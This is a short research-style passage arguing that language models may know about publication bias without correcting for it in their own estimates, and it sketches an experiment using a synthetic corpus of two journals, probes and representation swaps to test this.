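A model can explain publication bias without correcting for it. Suppose a published experiment reports a z of 2.5. A reader who knows that the record comes from the filtered world, where most effects are small, should expect a true effect of about 1.75. A reader who takes the record at face value assumes the unfiltered world and should expect about 2.6. A model corrects for the filter if its estimate is close to 1.75 when nobody has mentioned publication bias. If it estimates 2.6 but answers correctly when asked whether journals favour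 significant results, it has learned that fact about journals but doesn't apply it to its estimate.

Other failures suggest that this gap could be common. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, chat models could identify fan fiction as an unreliable source when asked, but repeated its claims anyway. None of the experiments on publication bias described here tests whether models correct for the bias unprompted, trains a probe to find a representation of the filter in a model's activations, or intervenes to change that representation. Other researchers may have tried, and these studies don't show that models lack such a representation.

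Researchers could run the test with a small artificial corpus containing two journals that each publish 60 percent of the reports they receive. One journal would accept every "yes" report and one in five "no" reports, while the other would reject reports at random. Some documents would list which authors had studied which facts, and others would later reveal the answers. Researchers could then give the trained model a list showing that five authors had submitted reports on a new fact to the journal that favors "yes", which published none of them.

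A model that represents the filter should predict "no". A model that has learned only that this journal's articles usually report a "yes" would have no basis for that prediction. If researchers replaced the first model's representation of the selective journal's rule with its representation of the random journal's rule, its prediction should move to about even odds, and its answers about familiar facts should stay the same.
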